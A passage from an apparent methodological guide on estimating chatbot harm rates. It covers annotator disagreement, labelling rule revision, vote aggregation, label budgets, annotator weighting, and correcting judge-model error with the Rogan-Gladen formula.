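| Slip | The annotator changes the label on a second look | Training, practice items, spot checks |
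| Unclear rule | Each annotator is consistent, but they read the same words differently | Reword the rule and add examples |
| Missing context | Annotators are unsure, and say the answer depends on something they can't see | Show more of the conversation |
| Different values | Annotators agree on what the response does and what the rule says, but not on whether it is harmful | Choose a standard openly, or report the views separately |

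Some disputes between labellers are not worth fixing because they don't affect the harm rate. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 responses to harmful programming requests into refusals, harmless information, answers with a warning and plain answers. Most disputes had one of two causes. Sometimes a labeller simply missed a short warning in a long answer. In other cases the rule was unclear, and labellers disagreed about how helpful a response must be to count as harmless information instead of a refusal. Neither kind of dispute changes a harm rate that counts both types of answer as harmful and the other two categories as harmless.

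The wrong fix can increase disagreement among annotators. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured how unsure individual annotators were separately from how much they disagreed with one another. For the 10% of online comments that annotators were most unsure about, adding context reduced uncertainty by 25.7%. For the 10% with the most disagreement, new guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. But adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because it gave people more to disagree about.

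Instructions can also be unclear even when annotators rarely all choose different labels. An ambiguous rule usually has two plausible readings, so it would split five annotators three to two rather than five ways. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that unclear instructions did not cause its remaining disputes, but its evidence is weak because it relies on all five annotators choosing different labels for only about 1% of items.

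### A medical advice rule, revised twice

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot "gives harmful medical advice", and the first version of the rule is just that phrase. Annotators A and B label 100 responses to health questions, many of them chosen because they look risky. They disagree about 18:

- Nine responses suggest ordinary self-care, such as honey for a cough, without mentioning a doctor. Only B flags them, because B thinks chatbots shouldn't give medical advice at all. A thinks the advice has to be dangerous. The rule is unclear.
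- Four recommend a common painkiller. Only A flags them, because the drug is dangerous for some people and A can't see whether the user mentioned an illness earlier. The context is missing.
- Three explain how to make taking an illegal drug less risky. Only B flags them, because B believes any help with drug use does harm. This is a difference of values.
- Two include a dangerous dose deep in a long response. Only B notices, and A agrees on a second look. These are slips.

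Version 2 of the rule is "Mark the response as harmful if following it would probably injure the user or delay urgent treatment." The nine self-care responses now count as harmless, and A corrects the two slips.

Version 3 adds the instruction "Judge the advice for the person described in the conversation." The annotators also now see the whole conversation. In three of the four painkiller cases, the user had mentioned kidney disease, so the advice was harmful. The full conversations also reveal three harmful responses that neither annotator had flagged. The evaluator's organisation then decides that safety information for people who already use drugs is harmless, and adds this to the rule. B still disagrees but applies it.

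| Version | Both harmful | Only A / only B | Neither | Harm rate from A / from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 / 14 | 72 | 14% / 24% |
| 2 | 12 | 4 / 3 | 81 | 16% / 15% |
| 3 | 18 | 0 / 0 | 82 | 18% / 18% |

The average of the two rates falls from 19% to 15.5% and then rises to 18%. Because the 100 responses stay the same, these changes come entirely from the instructions, the added context and the corrected slips. Three of the responses newly labelled harmful were never in dispute, so an evaluator who relabels only the disputed responses after a revision would miss them.

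The lack of disputes under version 3 proves little, because A and B have discussed every case. The size of the changes also wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic. Harmless self-care tips may far outnumber dangerous advice there, so version 2 could cut B's rate by a much larger factor.

### What annotators think they are judging

Annotators can't always explain the rules they follow, and asking them takes time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) instead infers the rules from the labels. The method first tags each conversation with the concepts it contains, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. It then finds a short list of concept combinations for each annotator that predicts which conversations they will label unsafe. Comparing this list with one fitted to expert labels shows where the annotator's standard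 differs from the experts'.

They applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators had labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

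In one disputed response, similar to the self-care cases in the example, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated annotators labelled the response unsafe, while most of those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Rewording the policy would settle the dispute only by siding with one group, which is why Oesterling and colleagues say the line between unclear rules and different values is often blurry.

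In tests on five judge models, the inferred rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels, so an evaluator should confirm a suspected rule by asking the annotator about a few items.

Annotators' written comments can also help identify what to revise. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 comments. Despite instructions to focus on the image, many annotators also judged the prompt behind it. Some treated distorted faces as disturbing or as a sign of pain, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Annotators also rated images as more harmful to other people than to themselves, so if a question doesn't specify who might be harmed, the harm rate can vary with whom annotators have in mind.

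Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines influence what annotators flag and how they justify it. But they did not compare different guidelines, and annotators commented on only 16.8% of the items they rated, so the study cannot show how much revising the guidelines would change the harm rate.

An experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows how wording can change a measured rate. One group of online workers checked whether items had certain features, such as high sugar content in a school meal. Another group saw a rule against those features and judged whether each item broke it. When the researchers counted any item with at least one banned feature as a violation, the first group's violation rate was higher than the second's in all four settings. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and 15 to 20 points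 for meals and pets.

Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. If one "yes" is enough to flag an item, and annotators wrongly answer "yes" to each question 5% of the time, independently, they will flag 14% of harmless items. However, the first group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Replacing a question about harm with a checklist may therefore raise the measured harm rate, even if annotators find the checklist easier to use.

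### One imposed standard or annotators' own views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply one standard regardless of their own views, from descriptive instructions, which ask for those views. In an experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

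| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People in the third group agreed with each other no more than those in the first, and on much the same posts. Telling people to apply a standard doesn't help if the standard is only a sentence or two, because they fill the gaps with their own opinions.

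The two approaches also give the harm rate different meanings. With prescriptive instructions, a rate of 5% means that 5% of responses break the stated rule. With descriptive instructions, the rate is the average share of annotators who object to a response. A rate of 5% could then mean that every annotator objects to 5 responses in 100, or that one annotator in 20 objects to every response. The evaluator should therefore publish how the labels are spread across items and who the annotators were. A descriptive rate also needs far more annotators, since Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds.

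When annotators disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule needs revising. With descriptive instructions, the evaluator may want to measure that disagreement, though it is hard to distinguish from carelessness.

A prescriptive standard is usually better for release decisions and repeated measurements, because it can stay the same when the annotators change. Descriptive instructions suit questions about how a particular group would react to a chatbot. A vague definition followed by a majority vote serves neither purpose, because it doesn't apply a clear standard and it hides the range of opinion. Prescriptive instructions still reflect somebody's values, so the evaluator should publish them and say who chose the standard.

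### Definitions hundreds of lines long

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, take the prescriptive approach much further. At Cisco, they wrote a separate document for each category of harm. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. It also includes exceptions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

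Each draft definition combined a short public description, the labelling team's notes on difficult cases and the prompt used by an automatic classifier. Where these conflicted, people debated the point and recorded a decision. Models from different companies then labelled real conversations using the drafts. When the models' labels differed, an AI system traced the difference to a passage in the definition and proposed a change, which a person accepted, edited or rejected.

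Berlin and Swanda compared people with models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Three people and three models read the same long definitions and judged whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 the members of each trio disagreed on, with the approximate count out of 392 in brackets.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
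|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 (17) | 37.9 (15) |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 (118) | 84.2 (33) |
| Hate speech | 23.0 (9) | 13.5 (5) |

The differences for harassment and hate speech amount to only a few conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, but piracy alone may explain much of it. The definition includes piracy, yet three of four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. Copyright was also the main source of instability in Zhang's experiment with different judge instructions. Since the labels concern the user's intent, the results don't show how consistently people would judge a chatbot's responses.

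Berlin and Swanda found two recurring annotator failures in the 91 cases where the human majority and the model majority reached different verdicts. Some annotators marked only the category that seemed to fit best, such as financial harm, and left out non-violent crime, which makes the measured rate of non-violent crime too low. Others flagged content that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking the required elements, and this inflates the rate. An evaluator could reduce both failures by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category and listing the required elements on the labelling form.

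### When higher agreement is misleading

A rule can be easy to apply and still miss the harm. In the medical example, the evaluator could replace version 3 with "flag any response that names a dose and does not mention a doctor". Annotators would almost always agree, but the rule might flag only 5 of the 18 harmful responses, along with 12 harmless ones, giving a rate of 17%. That is close to the 18% under version 3, so the evaluator could not detect the problem from either the agreement or the rate.

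Cisco's first harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 26 conversations that annotators had labelled as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. The published error rates imply that annotators flagged about 40 of the 392 conversations, the first definition about 20, and version 1.5 about 25. Elsewhere in the study, Berlin and Swanda treat flagging political criticism as an annotator failure, but here they moved the definition towards the annotators' view. They could not have determined from agreement alone whether to correct the definition or the annotators.

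Narrower definitions can also reduce disagreement simply because labellers flag less. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the long one cut disputes between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute such improvements to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target. The evaluator should check agreement on positives as well as the number of disputes. It also helps if experts choose some clear harms and near misses before anyone writes the rule, and if every version is tested on those examples.

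Agreement is also misleading if annotators discuss items before labelling them. A and B would have agreed on all 100 responses under version 1 if they had discussed each one first, but another pair might have settled the disputes differently. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching guide, calls such agreement circular evidence. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with Atlas.ti*, calls for annotators to follow written instructions and work independently of each other.

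Labellers can discuss the rules beforehand as long as they label independently. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did this, and their three labellers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95. But all three had co-written the study and worked out the definitions together, so they may have shared assumptions that the instructions leave out. A stricter test is to give the instructions to people who took no part in the discussion, since later rounds of labelling may depend on people like them.

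## Choosing the number of annotators and combining their labels

Good instructions reduce disagreement but rarely eliminate it, so the evaluator still has to combine several people's labels into one harm rate. Suppose three annotators label each of 1,000 responses. All three flag 10 responses, exactly two flag another 15, and only one flags another 45. Depending on the rule for combining the labels, the harm rate can range from 1.0%, if all three must flag a response, to 7.0%, if one flag is enough.

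| Rule | Harm rate | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 7.0% | How often at least one person in a panel of three objects |
| Majority | 2.5% | How often a panel of three would vote "harmful" |
| Unanimous | 1.0% | How often the harm is plain to the whole panel |
| Mean share of flags | 3.5% | The chance that a random annotator flags a random response |

The mean share is 105 flags divided by 3,000 labels. Unlike the other rates, it has the same expected value no matter how many annotators label each response. Adding annotators can only raise the any-flag rate and lower the unanimous rate.

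This matters most for very large panels. The 350 conversations that Oesterling and colleagues analysed, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers kept the ratings of 104 of the 123 raters, all from the United States. Even if each of the 104 independently flagged only 2% of harmless conversations, 88% of those conversations would get at least one flag. The any-flag rule is therefore better for choosing items for expert review than for measuring a rate.

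Majority voting works best when there is a right answer and annotators make errors independently. Suppose 1% of responses are truly harmful, and each annotator catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. With three annotators, the expected measured harm rate is 1.0% by majority vote, 2.8% if we average the share of annotators who flag each response, 6.8% if one flag is enough, and 0.5% if all three must flag it.

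Majority voting can't remove an error that most annotators share. When annotators disagree about values, it records only the more common view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that this happens with hate speech labels, but concedes that a two-to-one split may also mean one person misread the post. The evaluator can't tell a disagreement about values from a misreading by the votes alone, so they should ask some of the outvoted annotators to reread the posts.

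### Settling disputes or dropping them

Some evaluators leave out items that annotators disagree on. This changes the harm rate, because disputed items are usually more likely to be harmful than the rest. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models for harms to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled 525 responses, two annotators to each response. They agreed on 382, and a fifth rater settled the other 143, marking 57 as harmful and 86 as safe.

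| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful / total | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 67 / 525 | 12.8% |
| Drop them | 67 / 382 | 17.5% |
| Follow the fifth rater | 124 / 525 | 23.6% |
| Count each as half harmful (mean share) | 138.5 / 525 | 26.4% |
| Count all as harmful | 210 / 525 | 40.0% |

Kim and colleagues report the second and third rates, and the others are calculated from their counts. Including the disputed responses did not change the order of the three models, but it narrowed the gap between two types of disability. On agreed responses alone, the harm rate for prompts about vision was three times that for prompts about neurodiversity and learning (38.2% against 12.8%). After adjudication, it was about twice as high (37.3% against 17.5%).

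An adjudicated rate depends heavily on the adjudicator. The fifth rater was an expert in red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. If this rater had flagged half of the disputes instead of 40%, the harm rate would have been 26.4%. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators. With little extra work, a second person can check the first by settling a random sample of the disputes without seeing the first person's decisions. Adjudicators should also see some items the annotators agreed on, because two annotators can make the same mistake.

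Adjudication can also reduce the number of labels needed. When two annotators agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so the third annotator only needs to label the responses they disagree on. For 525 responses with 143 disagreements, that takes 1,193 labels instead of 1,575. The result is the same as a full three-person vote only if the third annotator comes from the same pool and works independently.

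Some disputes have no single correct answer. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognise a nickname for fans of a football team, while a Dutch reader may think of a wartime slur. They propose reporting a range for a model's performance instead of forcing one label on such items. Doing this for the DisaBench harm rate gives a range of 12.8% to 40.0%. That range is too wide if some of the disputes are annotator mistakes, so the evaluator should correct those first.

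### More items or more labels per item

With a fixed budget, the evaluator can label more items or label each item more often. Let qᵢ be the share of potential annotators who would flag item i. The average of qᵢ over all items is the harm rate as a mean share. If the evaluator draws N items and collects K independent labels for each, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var = σ²_between/N + σ²_within/(NK)

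Here σ²_between is the variance of qᵢ from item to item, and σ²_within is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), the variance among labels for the same item. If the budget is L labels, N is L/K, and the formula becomes

Var = (K × σ²_between + σ²_within) / L

The variance therefore rises with every extra label per item, unless all items are equally likely to draw a flag. Suppose the labels' variance is 0.02 between items and 0.03 within them, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 5.3%. With 3,000 labels on 3,000 items, the standard error is √(0.05/3,000), or 0.41 percentage points. It rises to √(0.09/3,000), or 0.55 points, with three labels on each of 1,000 items, and to 0.88 points with ten labels on each of 300 items.

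Repeated labels, like repeated responses to a prompt, make more sense when items are expensive. In the example, about four labels per item are best if adding an item costs as much as ten labels.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from emotion labels. Spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it in all 15 budget tests, and significantly better in 14. The second additional label for an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

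However, one label per item can only estimate the mean share. In the opening example, an evaluator who collected one label per response would get about 3.5% no matter how large the sample was, and could not tell that the majority rate was 2.5%. Estimating the majority rate requires several labels per item on at least a random subset of items.

#### Comparing two systems

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per item is also best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two automatic harm detectors. Suppose each label is correct with probability q > 1/2. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each instead divides the noise by √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items help more.

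Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for costly items, for label errors that favour the worse classifier, and for cases where the exact error rate matters more than the ranking. They also suggest first collecting several labels on a small sample to find out why annotators disagree.

Their theorem does not cover comparisons between two chatbots' harm rates, where false positives can reverse the advice to collect one label per response. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 1%, each annotator catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and there are 3,000 labels per chatbot. With one label per response, the expected difference is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.62. With a majority vote of three annotators on each of 1,000 responses, the expected difference is 0.89 points, with a standard error of 0.63. Voting is better here because the difference is larger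 relative to its standard error. When harm is this rare, most flags are false positives, and voting removes most of them. If annotators wrongly flag only 2% of harmless responses, one label per response is slightly better.

### The same people label many items

The variance formula treats each label as coming from a different person, but a few people usually do all the labelling. If J people share the work equally, differences in their strictness add σ²_annotator/J to the variance, as with judge models. Suppose the harm rates they would each find on the same items vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the other variances are as before.

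| Items × labels per item | Standard error, equally strict annotators | 3 annotators who differ | 30 annotators who differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 3 | 0.55 points | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 30,000 × 1 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

With three annotators, the standard error can't fall below 0.58 points, however many items they label. Splitting the original 3,000 labels among 30 people gives a more precise rate than collecting 30,000 labels from three people. The extra cost is mostly recruitment and training.

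Each annotator should get a random selection of items, because otherwise a strict annotator might label all the responses on one topic or from one chatbot. All annotators should also label a small common set with plenty of borderline cases, so that the evaluator can measure how much the annotators' standards differ. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, recommends modelling each annotator's baseline as a random effect, even for less subjective tasks.

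A small panel can also produce a false ranking of systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own study, in which three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The ordinary test, which treats these three people as the only annotators of interest, found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of models. When they treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population, no differences were significant. Of the three ways to remove one annotator, two changed the winner.

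As Anand found with judge models, extra items cannot make up for raters who favour particular systems. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that their three-person panel had a reliability of 0.34 and that reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators. With only three annotators, no number of sentences would raise reliability to 0.8. Even 27 may be too few, because the annotators disagreed about the models by more than the models' averages differed. The data are therefore compatible with no real difference between the models.

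### Why some studies want more than ten annotators per item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) often finds that more than ten labels per item work best, which seems to contradict the advice to collect one. The recommendations differ mainly because the paper compares models with the distribution of human labels instead of estimating a single rate.

The researchers simulated human labels using patterns from five datasets, then simulated two models. Model A answered as the human population would, while some of model B's answers were random. They looked for the smallest budget with which a statistical test could distinguish the models. One measure, accuracy, compares the most common human label for each item with the model's most common answer. Another, total variation, compares the full split of answers, so if people split 70 to 30 on an item, the model's answers should too.

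| Dataset | Accuracy: labels needed (per item) | Total variation: labels needed (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Toxicity, social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| D3code, offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

With one label per item, it looks as if either nobody or everybody objects to an item, so the label can't be used to check whether a model matches a 30% share. But a harm rate doesn't require an accurate share for each item, because it is an average over items and these errors cancel out. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more labels per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people who each try one meal give a good overall score, while 20 people who all try the same 50 meals reveal more about each meal.

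The best number of ratings per item also depends on the data. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Pandita and colleagues found that, on one measure, the smallest workable budget used 50 to 100 ratings per item for six of seven datasets and only one for the seventh. They have not tested their recommendations on newly collected labels, and their simulation assumes that labels on different items are independent.

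#### What changes when the simulation tracks annotators

Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in a follow-up published in May 2026, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real labels in two ways. The first method drew a new set of annotators for each item, which breaks the link between one person's labels on different items. The second kept each person's labels together, across all of DICES and, in Toxicity, within each batch of 20 comments labelled by the same people.

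Keeping the labels together raised the p-values. For accuracy on DICES with 5,000 labels, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. On Toxicity, the smallest budget that gave a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 labels for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few budgets. The result was significant with 500 labels but not 250 when labels were not kept together, and with 2,500 but not 1,000 when they were, so the true factor could be between 2 and 10.

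On DICES, keeping each person's labels together left most of the required budgets unchanged when 30% of model B's answers were random. When only 20% were random, it raised the budget for the F1 score from 5,000 to 50,000 labels, and the budget for accuracy from 25,000 labels to more than the largest budget tested. D3code, the third dataset, provides no evidence about this effect because the researchers ran it only with new annotators for each item.

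One label per item can still be the best choice, as it was for accuracy on Toxicity even as the total budget rose. But these results show that treating 3,000 labels from a handful of people as independent makes an interval too narrow. Evaluators should therefore store an anonymous annotator identifier with every label so they can resample people as well as items.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

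If the evaluator has reference labels, they can give better annotators more influence on the result. Let sⱼ be annotator j's sensitivity and fⱼ their false positive rate. The evaluator starts with the prior odds that an item is harmful, then multiplies by sⱼ/fⱼ for each annotator who flags the item and by (1 − sⱼ)/(1 − fⱼ) for each annotator who doesn't. This assumes that annotators make errors independently.

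Suppose 1% of items are harmful and two of three annotators flag an item. If each annotator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, the odds that the item is harmful are 0.0101 × 40 × 40 × 0.204, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance. With a false positive rate of 10%, the chance is only 13%, so the majority is probably wrong. To estimate the harm rate, the evaluator should average these probabilities across all items instead of rounding each to 0 or 1.

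*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) contrasts this approach with the Dawid–Skene method, which needs no reference labels. Dawid–Skene usually starts from a rough consensus, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, recalculates the labels with those rates, and repeats until the results stabilize. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two alternatives: GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty, and MACE, which looks for spammers by assuming that annotators either give the true label or produce noise.

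The evidence is mixed on whether these methods beat majority voting. In simulations of product labelling, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. The advantage fell to about three points without deliberately bad annotators, and grew to about nine to eleven points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Giving each annotator a single reliability weight barely helped, and made no difference with three votes per item.

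*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier studies in which simple majority voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The product simulation also favoured Dawid–Skene because its annotators made independent errors, as the method assumes.

Annotators' error rates are hard to estimate when harms are rare. An annotator who labels 500 items at a harm rate of 1% sees about five harmful ones, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 90%. Without reference labels, the method may also treat an error shared by most annotators as the correct label. If most annotators miss threats in an unfamiliar dialect, one who recognises them will appear to have a high false positive rate, and their labels will receive less weight.

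Removing unreliable annotators can also shift the harm rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65, so excluding them would raise the measured harm. The evaluator should set exclusion rules in advance and report the rate with and without the excluded annotators. Signs of careless work are a safer reason for exclusion than disagreement with the majority. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 DICES raters for such signs, which included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label.

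### When groups judge harm differently

Weighting annotators by accuracy suits prescriptive instructions, which set one standard for everyone. If the evaluator wants to know how a population would judge the responses, the annotators should represent that population. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, one of which flags 2% of responses and the other 6%. The average flag rate should be 4.0%, but it will be 2.8% if the first group supplies 80% of the labels.

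To correct this, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. In the paper's simulation, half the population was quick to see offence and half was slow to see it. Each tweet had labels from six people in the slow group and three in the quick group, so the weights were 0.75 and 1.5. The method copied each label from the quick group once, which brought the share of offensive labels close to that of a balanced pool.

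The copies add no information. Each tweet now appears to have 12 labels, but Kish's effective sample size is 8, less than the 9 labels collected. For a harm rate, it is simpler to use the weights directly and calculate the interval from the original labels. A study may need weights even if it planned for balanced groups. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in three age groups, but 49 of the 104 DICES raters they kept were from Generation Z, the youngest.

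Weights work properly only if the evaluator applies them before any vote. Suppose 30% of a population would flag a response. On average, 30% of annotators will flag it whatever the panel size, but a majority of three random annotators would flag it 22% of the time, and a majority of 15 would do so 5% of the time. Majority voting therefore hides the minority view more often as the panel grows. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns for this reason that recruiting diverse annotators is not enough if their labels are then aggregated. It adds that annotators from crowdworking sites do not represent most populations of interest, and that weighting by age or ethnicity may not fix this.

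Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had their own rules for identifying unsafe conversations that the majority had labelled safe. They suggest adding these rules to those inferred from the majority vote. This is a good way to find neglected harms, but the added rules can only increase the number of conversations marked unsafe, so the harm rate would no longer represent the judgments of either the majority or the population.

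Publishing a separate rate for each group avoids this problem but requires many annotators. DICES, for example, has 21 Asian raters after exclusions. If raters' strictness within a group of this size has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the group's rate has a standard error of at least 3.3 points, however many conversations they label.

A representative panel may also be the wrong choice for harms that mainly affect one group. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of people have a significant disability. In a random panel of three, disabled people would be the majority only about 7% of the time, so people without disabilities would usually decide which responses harm disabled people. An evaluator can reasonably let the affected group set the standard for such harms, as long as the evaluator states whose judgement the published rate reflects.

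## Using model judges and correcting for their errors

Large panels of people are expensive, so many evaluators have a judge model label every response and use people only to check it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) puts the cost of expert review in fields such as healthcare and law at several dollars per item, compared with cents for a judge model. The savings can be large for a common harm, but a judge that looks accurate can still get the rate of a rare harm badly wrong.

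### How small errors swamp a small rate

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are harmful and the judge flags 900 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The measured harm rate is therefore 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

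If θ is the true harm rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the rate the judge reports is

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

With this judge, even a perfectly safe chatbot would have a reported harm rate of 2%. Real improvements also look smaller than they are. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%, a cut of 15%. For common harms, missed cases matter more than false positives, so a true rate of 50% would be reported as 46%. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true rate is about 17%.

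Labelling more responses does not reduce this bias. With a million labelled responses, the ordinary 95% interval would run from 2.85% to 2.91%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows s and f can work backwards from the reported rate. Subtracting f from both sides of the formula gives p − f = θ(s − f), so

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it in this form to the failure rates of AI systems. In the example, it gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or exactly 1%.

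The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate, f. If the evaluator thinks f is 1% when it is really 2%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, more than double the true rate. If the evaluator thinks f is 3%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% gives a corrected rate of 1.13%.

To estimate s and f, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a set of items with labels from both people and the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. With n items labelled only by the judge, and a calibration set of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless items, the standard error is

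SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)

A larger n shrinks only the first term. Before using the formula, Lee and colleagues add about two harmful and two harmless labels to the judge's results, and one correct and one incorrect label to each half of the calibration set. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. These adjustments serve the same purpose as the extra items in the Agresti–Coull interval.

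Suppose the judge has labelled a million responses and people label a random 1,000 of them. They find 10 harmful responses, of which the judge flagged 9, and 990 harmless ones, of which it flagged 20. The corrected harm rate is 0.98%, with an interval from 0 to 2.1%. Using only the human labels would give a more precise estimate, since 10 harmful responses in 1,000 give a Wilson interval of 0.54% to 1.83%.

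#### Dividing the calibration set

About 95% of the variance in the example comes from the false positive rate, so most of the calibration set should be harmless responses. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of harmless to harmful items of roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − s))

The evaluator first labels a small pilot, with perhaps 10 items of each kind, to get rough values for s and f. In the example, the rule gives 938 harmless and 62 harmful items, with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for an equal split. The rule assumes that the judge's errors are small relative to the reported rate, which is false here. The exact optimum is 979 harmless and 21 harmful items, but it lowers the standard error only to 0.51, about what a random sample would give.

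Such a rule is hard to follow because nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have labelled them. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to label can bias the calibration. If people label only flagged responses, the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%, because the calibration set contains none of the harmful responses the judge missed. The evaluator can sample flagged responses at a higher rate, but must then use sampling weights to calculate s and f.

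#### How well the interval works

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly labeled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The corrected 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every accuracy. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors canceled out.

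They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. For six models, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is tolerable for a win rate near 50% but useless for a harm rate of 1%.

### Prediction-powered inference

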